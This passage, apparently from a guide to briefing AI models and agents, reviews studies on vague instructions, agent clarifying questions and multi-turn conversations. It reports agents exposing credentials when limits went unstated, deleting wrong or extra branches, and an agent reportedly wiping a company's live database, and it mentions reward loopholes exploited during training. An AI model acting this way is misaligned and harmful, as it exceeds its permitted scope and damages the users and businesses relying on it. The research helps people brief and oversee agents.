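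Running the same request several times can reveal some of the unstated details that a model fills in differently each time. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, removing details from programming tasks made models' answers 2.79 times as inconsistent on average. Even when the answers match, the developer still has to check them against the list of requirements, because models sometimes misinterpreted a task consistently.

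Someone writing a prompt for a single use doesn't need a test suite. Dana, the food bank manager, will read her report and can ask for changes, so she can leave out of the prompt anything she would immediately notice was missing, such as a summary at the start. It is more important to state requirements that she might not notice a finished draft had missed, such as keeping dealers' quotes separate from the model's own estimates.

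## Briefing an agent that will act on its own

Omissions are riskier when an AI system can send emails, edit files or change settings, because the user may see only the result, not the steps behind it. In 2026, three groups of researchers tested the effects of omissions by removing information from instructions. Missing goals mostly left the work unfinished, vague targets led to changes in the wrong place, and missing limits led to finished work that broke unstated rules.

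An agent here is a language model that can use tools, such as a file editor or an email account, and keeps choosing its next step until it stops. A harness is the software that runs this loop, giving the model information and carrying out its tool calls.

### Removing the goal, the context or the limits

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, such as transcribing audio, scheduling a meeting and setting permissions on a shared folder. They wrote a full instruction for each task and six weaker versions, which made one of three kinds of information either unclear or missing:

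- the goal, meaning the result the user wants and what counts as finished
- the context, such as which files, sources and tools to use
- the constraints, meaning what the agent may open, change or do without approval

In one task, the agent's full instruction is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an unclear goal, the instruction is to provide "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with no goal names the file but contains no request.

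The researchers tested five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). Each combination attempted every instruction three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as complete if the agent produced the intended result by the required steps. It counted as compliant if the agent kept to the constraints in the full instruction, including any missing from the version it received.

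| What was wrong with the instruction | Complete | Compliant | Both | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal unclear | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Context unclear | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints unclear | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
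| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

An unclear or missing goal lowered completion by an average of 57.2 points. Some of that drop was inevitable, because an agent given only a file name couldn't know that the user wanted a line count, and nobody answered when it asked. But this failure is easy to see, because in 80.0% of the runs with no goal, the agent left the task unfinished without breaking any constraint.

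When the context had problems, agents used about 66,600 more tokens per run, but only 23.6% of those runs were both complete and compliant, compared with 76.5% of runs with full instructions. Agents probably spent much of the extra effort comparing possible sources. GLM-5.3 running in Codex consulted irrelevant sources in 75.3% of runs with unclear context and 1.2% of runs with full instructions.

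Problems with the constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance by 73.0 points. When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than with full instructions, and every finished task broke a constraint.

A better model wouldn't necessarily have avoided these problems. The two GPT models did best with full instructions but came fourth and fifth out of five when information was unclear or missing.

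### Why a missing limit is hard to notice

In the meeting task, the agent had to find three times that suited people in different time zones and draft an invitation. The full instruction told it not to open protected profiles or a "validation packet" containing credentials. Without that rule, an agent could open both and still deliver three good times and an invitation, and the user would have to read the log of its actions to find out. When GLM-5.3 ran in Codex without constraints, it finished the task and exposed sensitive data in 119 of 141 runs.

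If a brief leaves out the goal, the agent usually leaves work unfinished, and if it leaves out context, the agent often gives a wrong answer or takes a long time. But if the agent breaks a constraint that the brief left out, the result may not show it, so the user has no reason to add the constraint next time.

Users seem to recognize this problem. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted complaints from Reddit into 23 kinds of failure and asked 73 experienced users to rate examples. The kinds users rated as more serious tended to be the ones they thought were harder to notice, though the researchers didn't test whether people actually missed them. Thirteen of 16 people had seen an agent be too flattering, which is visible in every reply. Only one of 14 had known an agent to expose private information, which could mean that it is rare or that people don't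 find out.

The fall in compliance to 4.7% still overstates the effect of forgetting a rule. In the meeting task, Huang and colleagues deleted the prohibition and also changed how they described the validation packet. In the full version, they said that it exposed protected credentials and was "not needed". In the version without constraints, they called it "the complete validation packet for this task" and told the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful. An agent that opened it was arguably doing as it was told. The result is good evidence that agents won't work out a hidden boundary, but weaker evidence about boundaries that a sensible person would infer.

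### Acting on the wrong thing and doing too much

In 2026, an agent was reportedly working on a test copy of PocketOS's systems when it deleted the company's live database and backups. This disrupted the work of car rental businesses that relied on the company. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, cite this as an example of an instruction that did not enforce the limits of a task.

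They built 69 families of tasks from documented incidents, known security flaws and the documented behavior of software tools. The tasks are routine jobs in running software, such as deleting an old branch (a separate line of work on a program's code) or silencing an alert. Within each family, the files, tools and correct action stayed the same while the wording varied in three ways:

- how clearly it stated the action, at four levels
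- how exactly it identified the target, at four levels, from a full name to a phrase like "the old one"
- whether the action affected something contained or something shared, where a mistake would spread and be hard to undo

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per family and 2,208 in all. The researchers tested five combinations of model and harness, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4. They switched off the setting that makes an agent ask permission before each command. A program compared the state of the system before and after each run.

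The program checked for two kinds of error: acting on the wrong target and doing too much. An agent asked to delete one abandoned branch acts on the wrong target if it deletes a colleague's branch instead, and does too much if it deletes the right branch with a command that also removes ten others. An agent can make both errors in one run.

Agents made at least one of these errors in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination. They did the right thing and nothing more in 15.5% to 36.8%. In most of the remaining runs, they took no action that the program recognized. Among the runs in which they acted, the error rate was 55.8% to 67.8%. The next table also covers only those runs.

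| Wording | Right action only | Wrong target | Did too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target at its vaguest | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Action stated clearly | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Action at its vaguest | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained effects | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Shared, hard to undo | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

An unclear target did the most damage. Each row averages over the other two dimensions, so even the first row includes instructions that named the target but were vague about the action. Agents could often work out a loosely worded action if they knew the target, but otherwise they usually picked a plausible target and changed that.

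Agents acted about as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when its effects were contained (65.5%). Mentioning that a system is live therefore isn't enough to make an agent careful. The kind of task mattered more. Agents did too much in 14.4% of all runs on organizing work, such as closing issues, but in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic, where one setting can affect many things at once.

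Two of the three models are small, so stronger models may do better. Requiring the user's permission might also prevent some errors in practice, but perhaps not many. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were probably harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything may not be reading closely.

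These results differ from those of Huang and colleagues, whose agents stayed compliant over 90% of the time when the context was poor, but much of the difference comes from the scoring. An agent that relied on the wrong figures in Huang and colleagues' sales report task would fail to complete it, whereas Ji and colleagues counted an agent that deleted the wrong branch as crossing a boundary. An agent that misinterprets a vague reference wastes effort if it only has to read something, but causes damage if it has to change something.

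### Answering a different question

Research agents, which search for documents and write a report, change very little in the world, but they still make many choices the user never sees. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* found that vaguer questions led to worse answers. But for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the share of citations that supported the claims attached to them didn't change significantly.

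This makes the problem hard to spot. Suppose someone wants to know which countries delivered HIV drugs to people's homes during the COVID-19 pandemic but leaves the pandemic out of the prompt. A report on home delivery over the past 20 years could be accurate and well sourced and still not answer the question, so checking its citations wouldn't reveal the omission.

The agents rarely pointed out the gap, and all three most often answered with no sign of having noticed it. Their searches also used fewer words from the user's question and more that appeared neither in the question nor in any document found so far, which suggests that the agents were filling the gap from their training. They found more new documents but didn't make more use of them in later searches.

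Sometimes an agent stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, those answers lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed no gap. Stating the assumption probably didn't cause the loss, since agents may notice a gap only when it is large. A stated assumption at least lets the user see what to correct.

### What people leave out when they instruct real agents

In all three studies, researchers or a program decided what to remove. Huang and colleagues had a model draft the weaker instructions, then reviewed them and took care that the tools didn't reveal the missing information. Real files and past messages often do reveal it. Few people would name a file without asking for anything. Ji and colleagues based their tasks on real incidents but produced the vaguer wordings by swapping phrases in and out.

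*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* has the best evidence that its omissions are realistic. The researchers collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and picked out 203 cases in which someone reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final question included information missing from the first. Of those 176, 45% added a limit on scope, 37% a precise term and 33% a preference.

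They then removed the same kinds of information from the final questions and asked GPT-4o to distinguish the resulting questions from the ones people had first written. It was right 58% of the time in one test and 54% in another, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the artificial questions look natural, but not that they leave out the same things people do. The sample was also only three people, and they may have thought of some of the added details only after seeing the first answer.

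Logs from coding agents cover far more people. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done, and found 16,118. An unclear or incomplete instruction was a cause of 15.36% of these, and of 44.10% of those in which the agent had misread what the developer wanted, for example by building a page that scrolls forever instead of numbered pages. The model's labels for causes matched those of human experts only 72% of the time, and it couldn't determine a cause in over a quarter of cases.

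The most common complaint, at 38.33%, was that the agent had broken a constraint the developer had stated, so writing a limit down doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect it. This figure is a share of complaints and can't be compared directly with the 98.7% compliance that Huang and colleagues found with full instructions, which is a share of all runs. Real sessions are also longer and can contain many more rules than the benchmark's short tasks.

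We can't tell from these logs how often people leave out a limit that matters, because Tang and colleagues counted only failures that developers noticed and objected to in the conversation. They would not have counted an agent opening a private file if the developer never found out.

Real users also supply many requirements as they go. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts. In the most common type of session, the user was an "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and keeps correcting details. In some others, the user was a "vague requester", who leaves most decisions to the agent. These results don't independently confirm those of Tang and colleagues, whose data included an earlier release of the same sessions. They do suggest that a one-shot benchmark exaggerates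 the harm from gaps a user would notice and correct, but not from gaps a user would never see.

Many developers keep a file of instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of every session. Chatlatanagulchai and Li (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, examined 2,303 such files. About three quarters described how to run tests, but only 14.8% mentioned security. Some projects may not need a security rule, so the figure doesn't measure omissions exactly. Developers seem to build up these files much as they do other prompts. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which developers said they change the files mainly to correct an agent's errors, usually by adding a prohibition.

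### Goal, target, limits, context

These results suggest covering four things before letting an agent start:

1. **Goal.** Say what should exist or be different at the end, and how the agent can tell that it has finished. As Huang and colleagues point out, a diagnosis, a proposed change and an applied change are different results.
2. **Target.** Name the exact file, account or group of people, and mention anything the agent could mistake for it.
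3. **Limits.** Say what the agent may not open, change, send or delete, and what needs your approval.
4. **Context.** Add facts about your situation that the agent can't look up.

Huang and colleagues recommend a different order, with constraints first, then the goal and then the inputs, because agents rarely ask about constraints. That is a good reason, but a constraint such as "change nothing else" is easier to write once the goal is clear. None of these studies tested either order, and Vasileva found that a constraint's position in a list hardly affected whether models met it. The order mainly helps the writer remember everything. A writer who is short of time should cut context before cutting constraints.

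Weaker evidence from real projects supports the first two items. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) compared written tasks that led a coding agent to produce an accepted change with tasks that didn't. The successful ones were shorter, had a clear scope and pointed to the relevant parts of the project, though they may have been shorter simply because easier tasks take fewer words to describe. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten developers, and the four who both did well and could explain their results were the most likely to say what counted as done. The sample is too small to show that saying this helped.

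Limits are probably the hardest to think of. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students gave an agent five everyday tasks and were bothered more by actions they wouldn't have authorized than by its mistakes. They may not have known where their limits were until the agent crossed them. When Mittal and colleagues asked people to describe a time an agent had let them down, the answers covered only 14 of the 23 kinds of failure, although at least one person recognized each kind when shown an example. The gap is partly explained by each person describing just one occasion, but it resembles what Bond and colleagues found with objectives. It may therefore help to go through what the agent can access and ask, for each item, whether the agent could read, change, send or delete something it shouldn't.

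### A worked instruction

Suppose that Dana, the fictional food bank manager, has an agent that can use her files and email. She might write:

> Clear out the old volunteers and tell everyone about the new Saturday shift.

This has a goal, but "clear out" could mean deleting people's records or moving them. "Old" could mean people who have left or people who haven't worked recently, and "everyone" could include donors. The agent could send 400 emails before Dana saw any of them. Using the four headings, she writes:

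> In the file "Volunteers 2026" in the Rota folder, not the copy in Archive, move volunteers who have left to the "Former" sheet. Someone has left only if the status column says "left". If someone's status is blank, leave them where they are and give me their name. Our winter drivers have had no shifts since March but are still volunteers. Then draft one email telling the remaining volunteers about the new Saturday shift, which runs from 9 to 12. Do not delete any records, change any other file, send any email or open the Donors folder. You have finished when every name is on exactly one sheet and the email is in my drafts.

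The target line prevents the most likely damage, which is editing the wrong list or removing the wrong people. The line about winter drivers states a fact that only Dana knows, and without it an agent might report those drivers as people who seem to have left. The last limit gives the agent something safe to do when the records don't answer a question. Dana didn't need to explain how to move a row or write a friendly email.

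She shouldn't rely on the wording alone, because agents sometimes ignore stated limits. If her software allows it, she can limit the agent to the Rota folder and let it create drafts but not send them. For risky actions, Ji and colleagues recommend enforcing limits outside the agent like this, so that they hold even when the model makes a mistake. Afterward, she should check both the draft and the list of files the agent opened and changed, since even a perfect email wouldn't show whether the agent had been in the Donors folder.

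## Finding missing requirements through questions and sample outputs

Dana wrote her instructions to the agent by herself, so she left out any limit that didn't occur to her. The system could help by asking her questions before it starts or by showing her sample outputs to react to. Both methods can bring out wishes that people leave out of their own prompts. But models often fail to ask when they should, and they use details less well when they're spread over several messages than when they arrive in one.

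### Letting a model run the interview

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested whether a model can learn more by asking people what they want than by reading what they write on their own. GPT-4 interviewed participants in a chat window for five minutes, using one of three methods:

- open questions, such as which hobbies the person enjoys and why
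- yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person likes reading about health
- example cases to judge, such as an invented article or an unusual email address

Other participants had up to five minutes to write a paragraph describing their preferences. The subject was which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Everyone then answered yes or no to new cases, and GPT-4 used each person's interview or paragraph to estimate how likely they were to say yes. GPT-4's score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the person said no, it scored 0.2.

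The interviews did better than the paragraphs in six or seven of ten comparisons, depending on whether the score also counted speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three subjects, though the sample was too small to confirm the difference on stealing bread. Participants found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and usually found yes-or-no questions and example cases less demanding.

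The paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions about email addresses slightly worse than they were with no information about the person. That could be chance, but some people had written rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Showing that person a sample ".edu" address while they were writing the rule would have exposed the conflict.

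People also overestimated how much their paragraphs covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who wrote about articles rated their coverage at 5.3 on average before seeing the new cases and 3.9 afterward. Among those who wrote about stealing bread, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. They had little sense of what was missing until they saw it, like the students who reread their lists of objectives and added nothing.

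The experiment is good evidence that a short interview can gather at least as much information as a paragraph written in the same time. It is weaker evidence that an interview leads to a better report or program, because GPT-4 only had to predict yes-or-no answers. Each method also had only 19 to 31 participants per topic.

### Whether agents notice that something is missing

Li and colleagues told the model to ask questions, but an agent in ordinary use has to decide for itself whether it needs to. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 written reports of real software problems. GPT-4o shortened the reports by removing details such as error messages. Agents then received the full report, the short one, or the short one with a chance to question a simulated user. GPT-4o also played the user, answering from the full report and saying so when it didn't have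 the information.

When the agents had to ask questions, the answers improved performance by up to 74% over the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. The answers recovered much of the performance lost with the short reports, but no agent did as well as it did with the full report from the start.

The researchers then made asking questions optional and gave the agents full and short reports at random. In one version of the instructions, they told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and in another that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each agent failed to ask about a short report and how often it asked about a full one.

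| Model | Failed to ask, mild wording | Asked needlessly, mild wording | Failed to ask, strong wording | Asked needlessly, strong wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

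Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds under the stronger wording. Llama began asking about nearly everything, DeepSeek asked much less, and Qwen never asked. Adding "ask me if anything is unclear" to a prompt is therefore worth trying, but a lack of questions doesn't show that the prompt is complete.

The test can't show whether a silent agent missed the gap or noticed it and carried on. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask about it, which suggests that silent agents often notice the gap.

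The agents also differed in what they asked. The two Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked roughly four questions per task, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen asked six and got about the same amount of information. DeepSeek often asked about technical details that the person reporting a problem might not know. An agent that can search the files should do so before asking, and then ask only for information that the user alone has.

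All these models are now old, and newer ones may be better at noticing gaps. The short reports left out more than real vague reports usually do, which should have made the gaps easier to spot. The simulated user also never lost patience, so the gains from asking may be smaller with real people.

### Training models to ask

Several groups have since trained models to ask better questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that instructions alone weren't enough: models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply helps:

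gain = log p(y | q, r) − log p(y | q)

Here q is the request, r is the user's reply, y is the correct answer, and p is the probability under a fixed reference model. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If the question is so vague that the reply adds nothing, the gain is zero. A separate reward or penalty, based on whether the request was ambiguous, teaches the model when to ask.

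This method needs tasks for which someone already knows the correct answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a way to create many of them. The researchers break a complete description into details, hide some, and rewrite the rest as a natural request. The model then gets a higher reward for questions that recover more useful information, and the researchers report that what it learns carries over to human users. Because every hidden detail was written down beforehand, this training can teach a model to recover what a user knows but left out, but it may not teach the model to help someone who hasn't yet worked out what they want.

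Trained models still make mistakes about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its agent asked a question for 85.6% of the vague instructions in one benchmark. This was the highest rate among the methods compared, but it still left about one vague instruction in seven without a question. The agent chose correctly between asking and answering for 83.95% of all instructions, vague or clear.

Knowing that something is missing isn't enough to decide which question to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) distinguishes how much a piece of information affects the result from whether the user can supply it. A question may score well on one and badly on the other. For example, the name of a faulty function could be decisive for a programmer, but someone who only uses the program is unlikely to know it. The researchers measured the effect of information on the result across 700 underspecified programming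 tasks. They used Shapley values, which average what each kind of information contributes over every order in which the kinds could be added.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Questions take time, and too many will annoy people. Most of this research uses simulated users, so it is hard to say how many is too many. Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that six questions per task could overwhelm someone, but they didn't test this. Li, Tamkin and colleagues did measure effort with people, but their participants were paid for a five-minute session and weren't trying to finish something else.

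Li, Tamkin and colleagues describe the trade-off as keeping this total as low as possible:

α × cost + β × disagreement

The cost is the time and mental effort the person spends. Disagreement measures how far the system's choices differ from the person's own, and α and β set how much each matters. This suggests that if the answer to a question would prevent a mistake, the question is worth asking when p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the system's best guess is wrong, L is the time the mistake would waste, and c is the time needed to answer.

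Suppose Dana takes 10 seconds to answer any question. An agent drafting an email isn't sure whether to use first names. It has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, but she could fix the mistake in 20 seconds. The expected loss is 6 seconds, less than the time she'd take to answer, so the agent should guess. It is fairly sure that "everyone" doesn't include donors, with a 5% chance of being wrong. But if it emails the wrong 400 people, Dana will spend three hours apologizing. The expected loss is nine minutes, so it should ask. These figures are invented, and an agent would rarely know them exactly, but the difference is large enough that rough estimates would do.

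The rule also favors asking about mistakes the user wouldn't notice, such as opening a private file, because L then includes any harm done before someone finds out.

### Details that arrive one at a time

Questions and corrections both spread a person's requirements over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested how well models handle this. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split each of 600 complete instructions into small pieces, covering six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving math problems. A simulated user gave the general request first, then revealed at most one more piece per message.

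One of the math problems is about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, while two melt every 15 minutes. The user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and adds the numbers later. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers just before then will calculate three hours. It then has to discard that answer, because eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

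Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower when models received the instructions in pieces over a conversation than when they received the original instructions. Putting all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list kept 95.1% of the original performance, so most of the loss came from spreading the pieces over a conversation rather than from splitting and rewording the instructions.

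The models could often still do the tasks, but less reliably. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The score near the top of each set of ten fell by only 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

Models tended to give a full answer too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then relied too much on that answer when new information arrived. Long replies made this worse because they contained more assumptions. Translation was an exception. When the user supplied a document two sentences at a time, the two models tested did about as well as when they received it all at once, because new sentences didn't change the translation of earlier ones. So a late requirement is likely to do more harm if it affects the whole answer. For example, asking late for an extra paragraph at the end of a report is safer than mentioning after three drafts that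 the readers are children.

The main test was harsh in one way, since few people reveal one small detail per message. But in a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became less reliable even when the information came in just two messages. The scoring was also generous because a model had several chances to get the answer right. Each conversation received the score of its best answer, as Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*.

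Repeating the details helped, but not enough. These are GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the details arrived | Score |
|---|---|
| All in one message, as a list | 90.9 |
| One per message | 59.1 |
| One per message, repeating all earlier details each time | 65.3 |
| One per message, then a message restating everything | 76.6 |

Even after a message restating all the requirements, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it saw the same list at the start of a conversation. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to summarize everything you have told it, then starting a new conversation with that summary. Reading the summary first can help, because the model may have mixed its own assumptions with your requirements.

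### Whether newer models still lose track

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and still found a loss of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% when writing Python code.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested still newer models and scored only the final answer. Spreading the details out lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5's by 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. The researchers then replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it answer the last message again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected the answer in 50.9% of the failed conversations but made it wrong in 14.7% of the successful ones. A model's earlier replies can therefore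 mislead it, but they can also contain useful work, and removing them lowered scores on programming tasks. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) likewise found that removing earlier replies recovered part of the loss on math problems.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) separately tests how models perform when users add a detail late, change their minds, or switch to a related task. The table shows the percentage of tasks GPT-5.5 got right.

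| What happened in the conversation | Math | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stated at once | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Two details added later | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Two details changed | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Two switches of task | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All six of these | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

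Each column covers only 50 to 200 tasks, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Still, adding two details late lowered GPT-5.5's scores only slightly, except in web research, where it lost 19 points. Tack and colleagues suggest that material from earlier steps can distract a model, which may be why a research agent does worse when it starts searching before it has the full question. A user can probably add a forgotten detail to a short exchange with a recent model without starting again. For a long search, or after switching tasks, a new conversation is safer.

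Training can remove much of the remaining performance loss, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained models to hold back or ask when information was missing. With that training alone, the models put off answering too often. The researchers then trained each model to answer the last message of a conversation as it would have if a single message had contained all the same details. This closed 75% to 100% of the gap between conversations and single messages on math problems. Since the models learned from their own single-message answers, the gap came mostly from how they handled conversations, not from a lack of mathematical ability. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) also reports large improvements from rewarding models for holding back as well as for correct answers.

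### Criteria that change during grading

Interviews miss some requirements because people recognize them only when they see an output. Practitioners' criteria drifted as they graded outputs in EvalGen, a tool that Shankar and colleagues built to help people check a model's outputs automatically. EvalGen suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each, as short programs or as instructions for another model. The person grades a sample of outputs, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those grades.

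People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover some of their criteria by grading. Suppose the trip advisor's developer approves ten itineraries, then sees one with a five-hour drive on the first day and decides to limit daily travel. Some of the first ten may break the new rule. If the developer doesn't regrade them, the tool may choose checks that allow long drives, because itineraries with long drives are still marked as approved. It's best to treat the first round of grades as a draft and revise it once new criteria stop appearing.

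Other criteria don't depend on seeing an output. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* compares criteria that domain experts, ordinary users and language models wrote before and after seeing a response. The experts, who worked in nutrition and math teaching, went well beyond what the prompt asked for, especially before they had seen a response. Those in nutrition considered dietary science, what helps people change their habits, and what the imagined user would need. Someone without that training might read several diet plans without noticing that one is unsound, so looking at more samples doesn't replace asking an expert.

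Experts' criteria may also be more stable. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a project in which teaching experts set criteria for a chatbot and then tried it. They made no major changes to the structure of the criteria, though the team recorded several usability problems. This was one project, and the experts had already worked on the criteria in earlier sessions. The team may also have recorded some new wishes as usability problems instead of adding them to the criteria.

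### Whether questions reveal wishes or create them

A question or sample might create the preference it seems to uncover. Psychologists call preferences that people form while answering "constructed preferences". If Dana had no view on whether a letter should include a personal story, a moving example might make her want one, and a clumsy example might make her want to leave stories out. Her original prompt wouldn't have omitted this preference, because she didn't have it when she wrote the prompt.

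Li, Tamkin and colleagues checked whether the interviews changed people's views by comparing people GPT-4 had interviewed with people who had written paragraphs. For each new case, about the same share of both groups said yes. This is good evidence that the interviews didn't push everyone in one direction, but it can't rule out changes that cancel out, such as some people becoming stricter about stealing bread and others more lenient. Writing a paragraph could also shape someone's views, so neither group shows what people would have said with no preparation.

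The temporary shifts in *Deflecting the Value Compass* suggest that longer conversations may have more influence. Shankar and colleagues also concluded that some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs people had seen. Criteria that experts wrote before seeing any response can't have come from the response, though the prompt could still have shaped them.

The participant who accepted the ".edu" address may instead have had a stable sense of what an email address looks like but described it badly. The example would then have corrected the description without changing the preference.

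A practical way to tell these cases apart is to see whether the wish lasts. The students in Bond and colleagues' study still considered objectives from the master list important several days after selecting them. Someone who adds a requirement after seeing a sample could wait a day, then check whether it still matters with a different sample. This is rarely worth the trouble for a single letter, since a wish formed a minute ago can still be a good reason to change the letter. It matters more for a prompt that will serve thousands of users, where a reaction to one odd output could become a permanent rule.

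### One vague request, three methods

Suppose Dana is about to ask a model to "write a letter to our donors about the winter". She first tries a question, a pair of sample outputs and a checklist to find requirements she has left out. The results in this example are invented.

| Method | What Dana sees | What she adds |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What should donors do after reading the letter? | Come to the open day in March. Don't ask for more money. |
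| Sample pair | One letter tells a family's story. The other gives only figures. | Neighbors must not be able to recognize a family. |
| Checklist | Readers, purpose, length, facts, things to leave out | A third of the donors are local businesses. |

The question reveals a fact that the model couldn't have predicted, since most charities write to donors to ask for money. Dana answers it in a few seconds, but the answer reveals nothing about families or businesses because the question didn't mention them.

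The sample pair takes longer to read. Dana would probably not have thought of privacy if someone had asked what kind of letter she likes, but she notices the problem as soon as she recognizes the family. The two letters should otherwise be alike, because if the one with the story were also twice as long, she might reject it without knowing whether the length or the story bothered her.

Her first reaction is to ban stories. To test that rule, she asks for another version with the names, street and children's ages removed, and she likes it. She had objected only to identifying people, so a rule based on the first sample alone would have been too strict.

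Dana can fill in the checklist without a model or a draft. The "Readers" heading reminds her of the businesses, but only because she stops to think about who is on the mailing list. No heading covers privacy. "Things to leave out" might have prompted her to think of it, but she writes "jargon" there and moves on.

She now has requirements scattered across several messages, along with three drafts she doesn't want. She opens a new conversation and writes:

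> Write a one-page letter to everyone who gave to our food bank last year. About a third are local businesses, so the wording must suit both companies and individuals. Thank them, describe the winter using the figures and family story below, and invite them to our open day on March 14. Do not ask for money. Leave out names, streets, children's ages and anything else that could identify the family. If you need a fact that isn't here, ask me before writing.

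She pastes the figures and the story into a new conversation but leaves out the old drafts. One draft ended with an appeal for donations, and the model might have kept building on it in the old conversation.

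## Writing a reward function

A vague prompt can still work because a language model fills some of the gaps from general knowledge, but a learning algorithm only maximizes the reward it is given. People who write reward functions can forget to include things they want, just as prompt writers do. In the studies that observed them at work, however, the more common mistake was choosing reward values that encouraged something other than what they knew they wanted.

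### Trial and error

Experts usually write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Fifteen had started from someone else's reward function, and seven had seen their agent exploit a loophole. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight self-driving research teams that described their process had also used trial and error.

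As with prompts that developers build up this way, the designer notices a mistake only if it shows up in the runs they happen to watch.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

To study the process directly, Booth and colleagues used Hungry Thirsty, the grid task with food and water, in which the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Eating satisfies the agent for only one step, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again.

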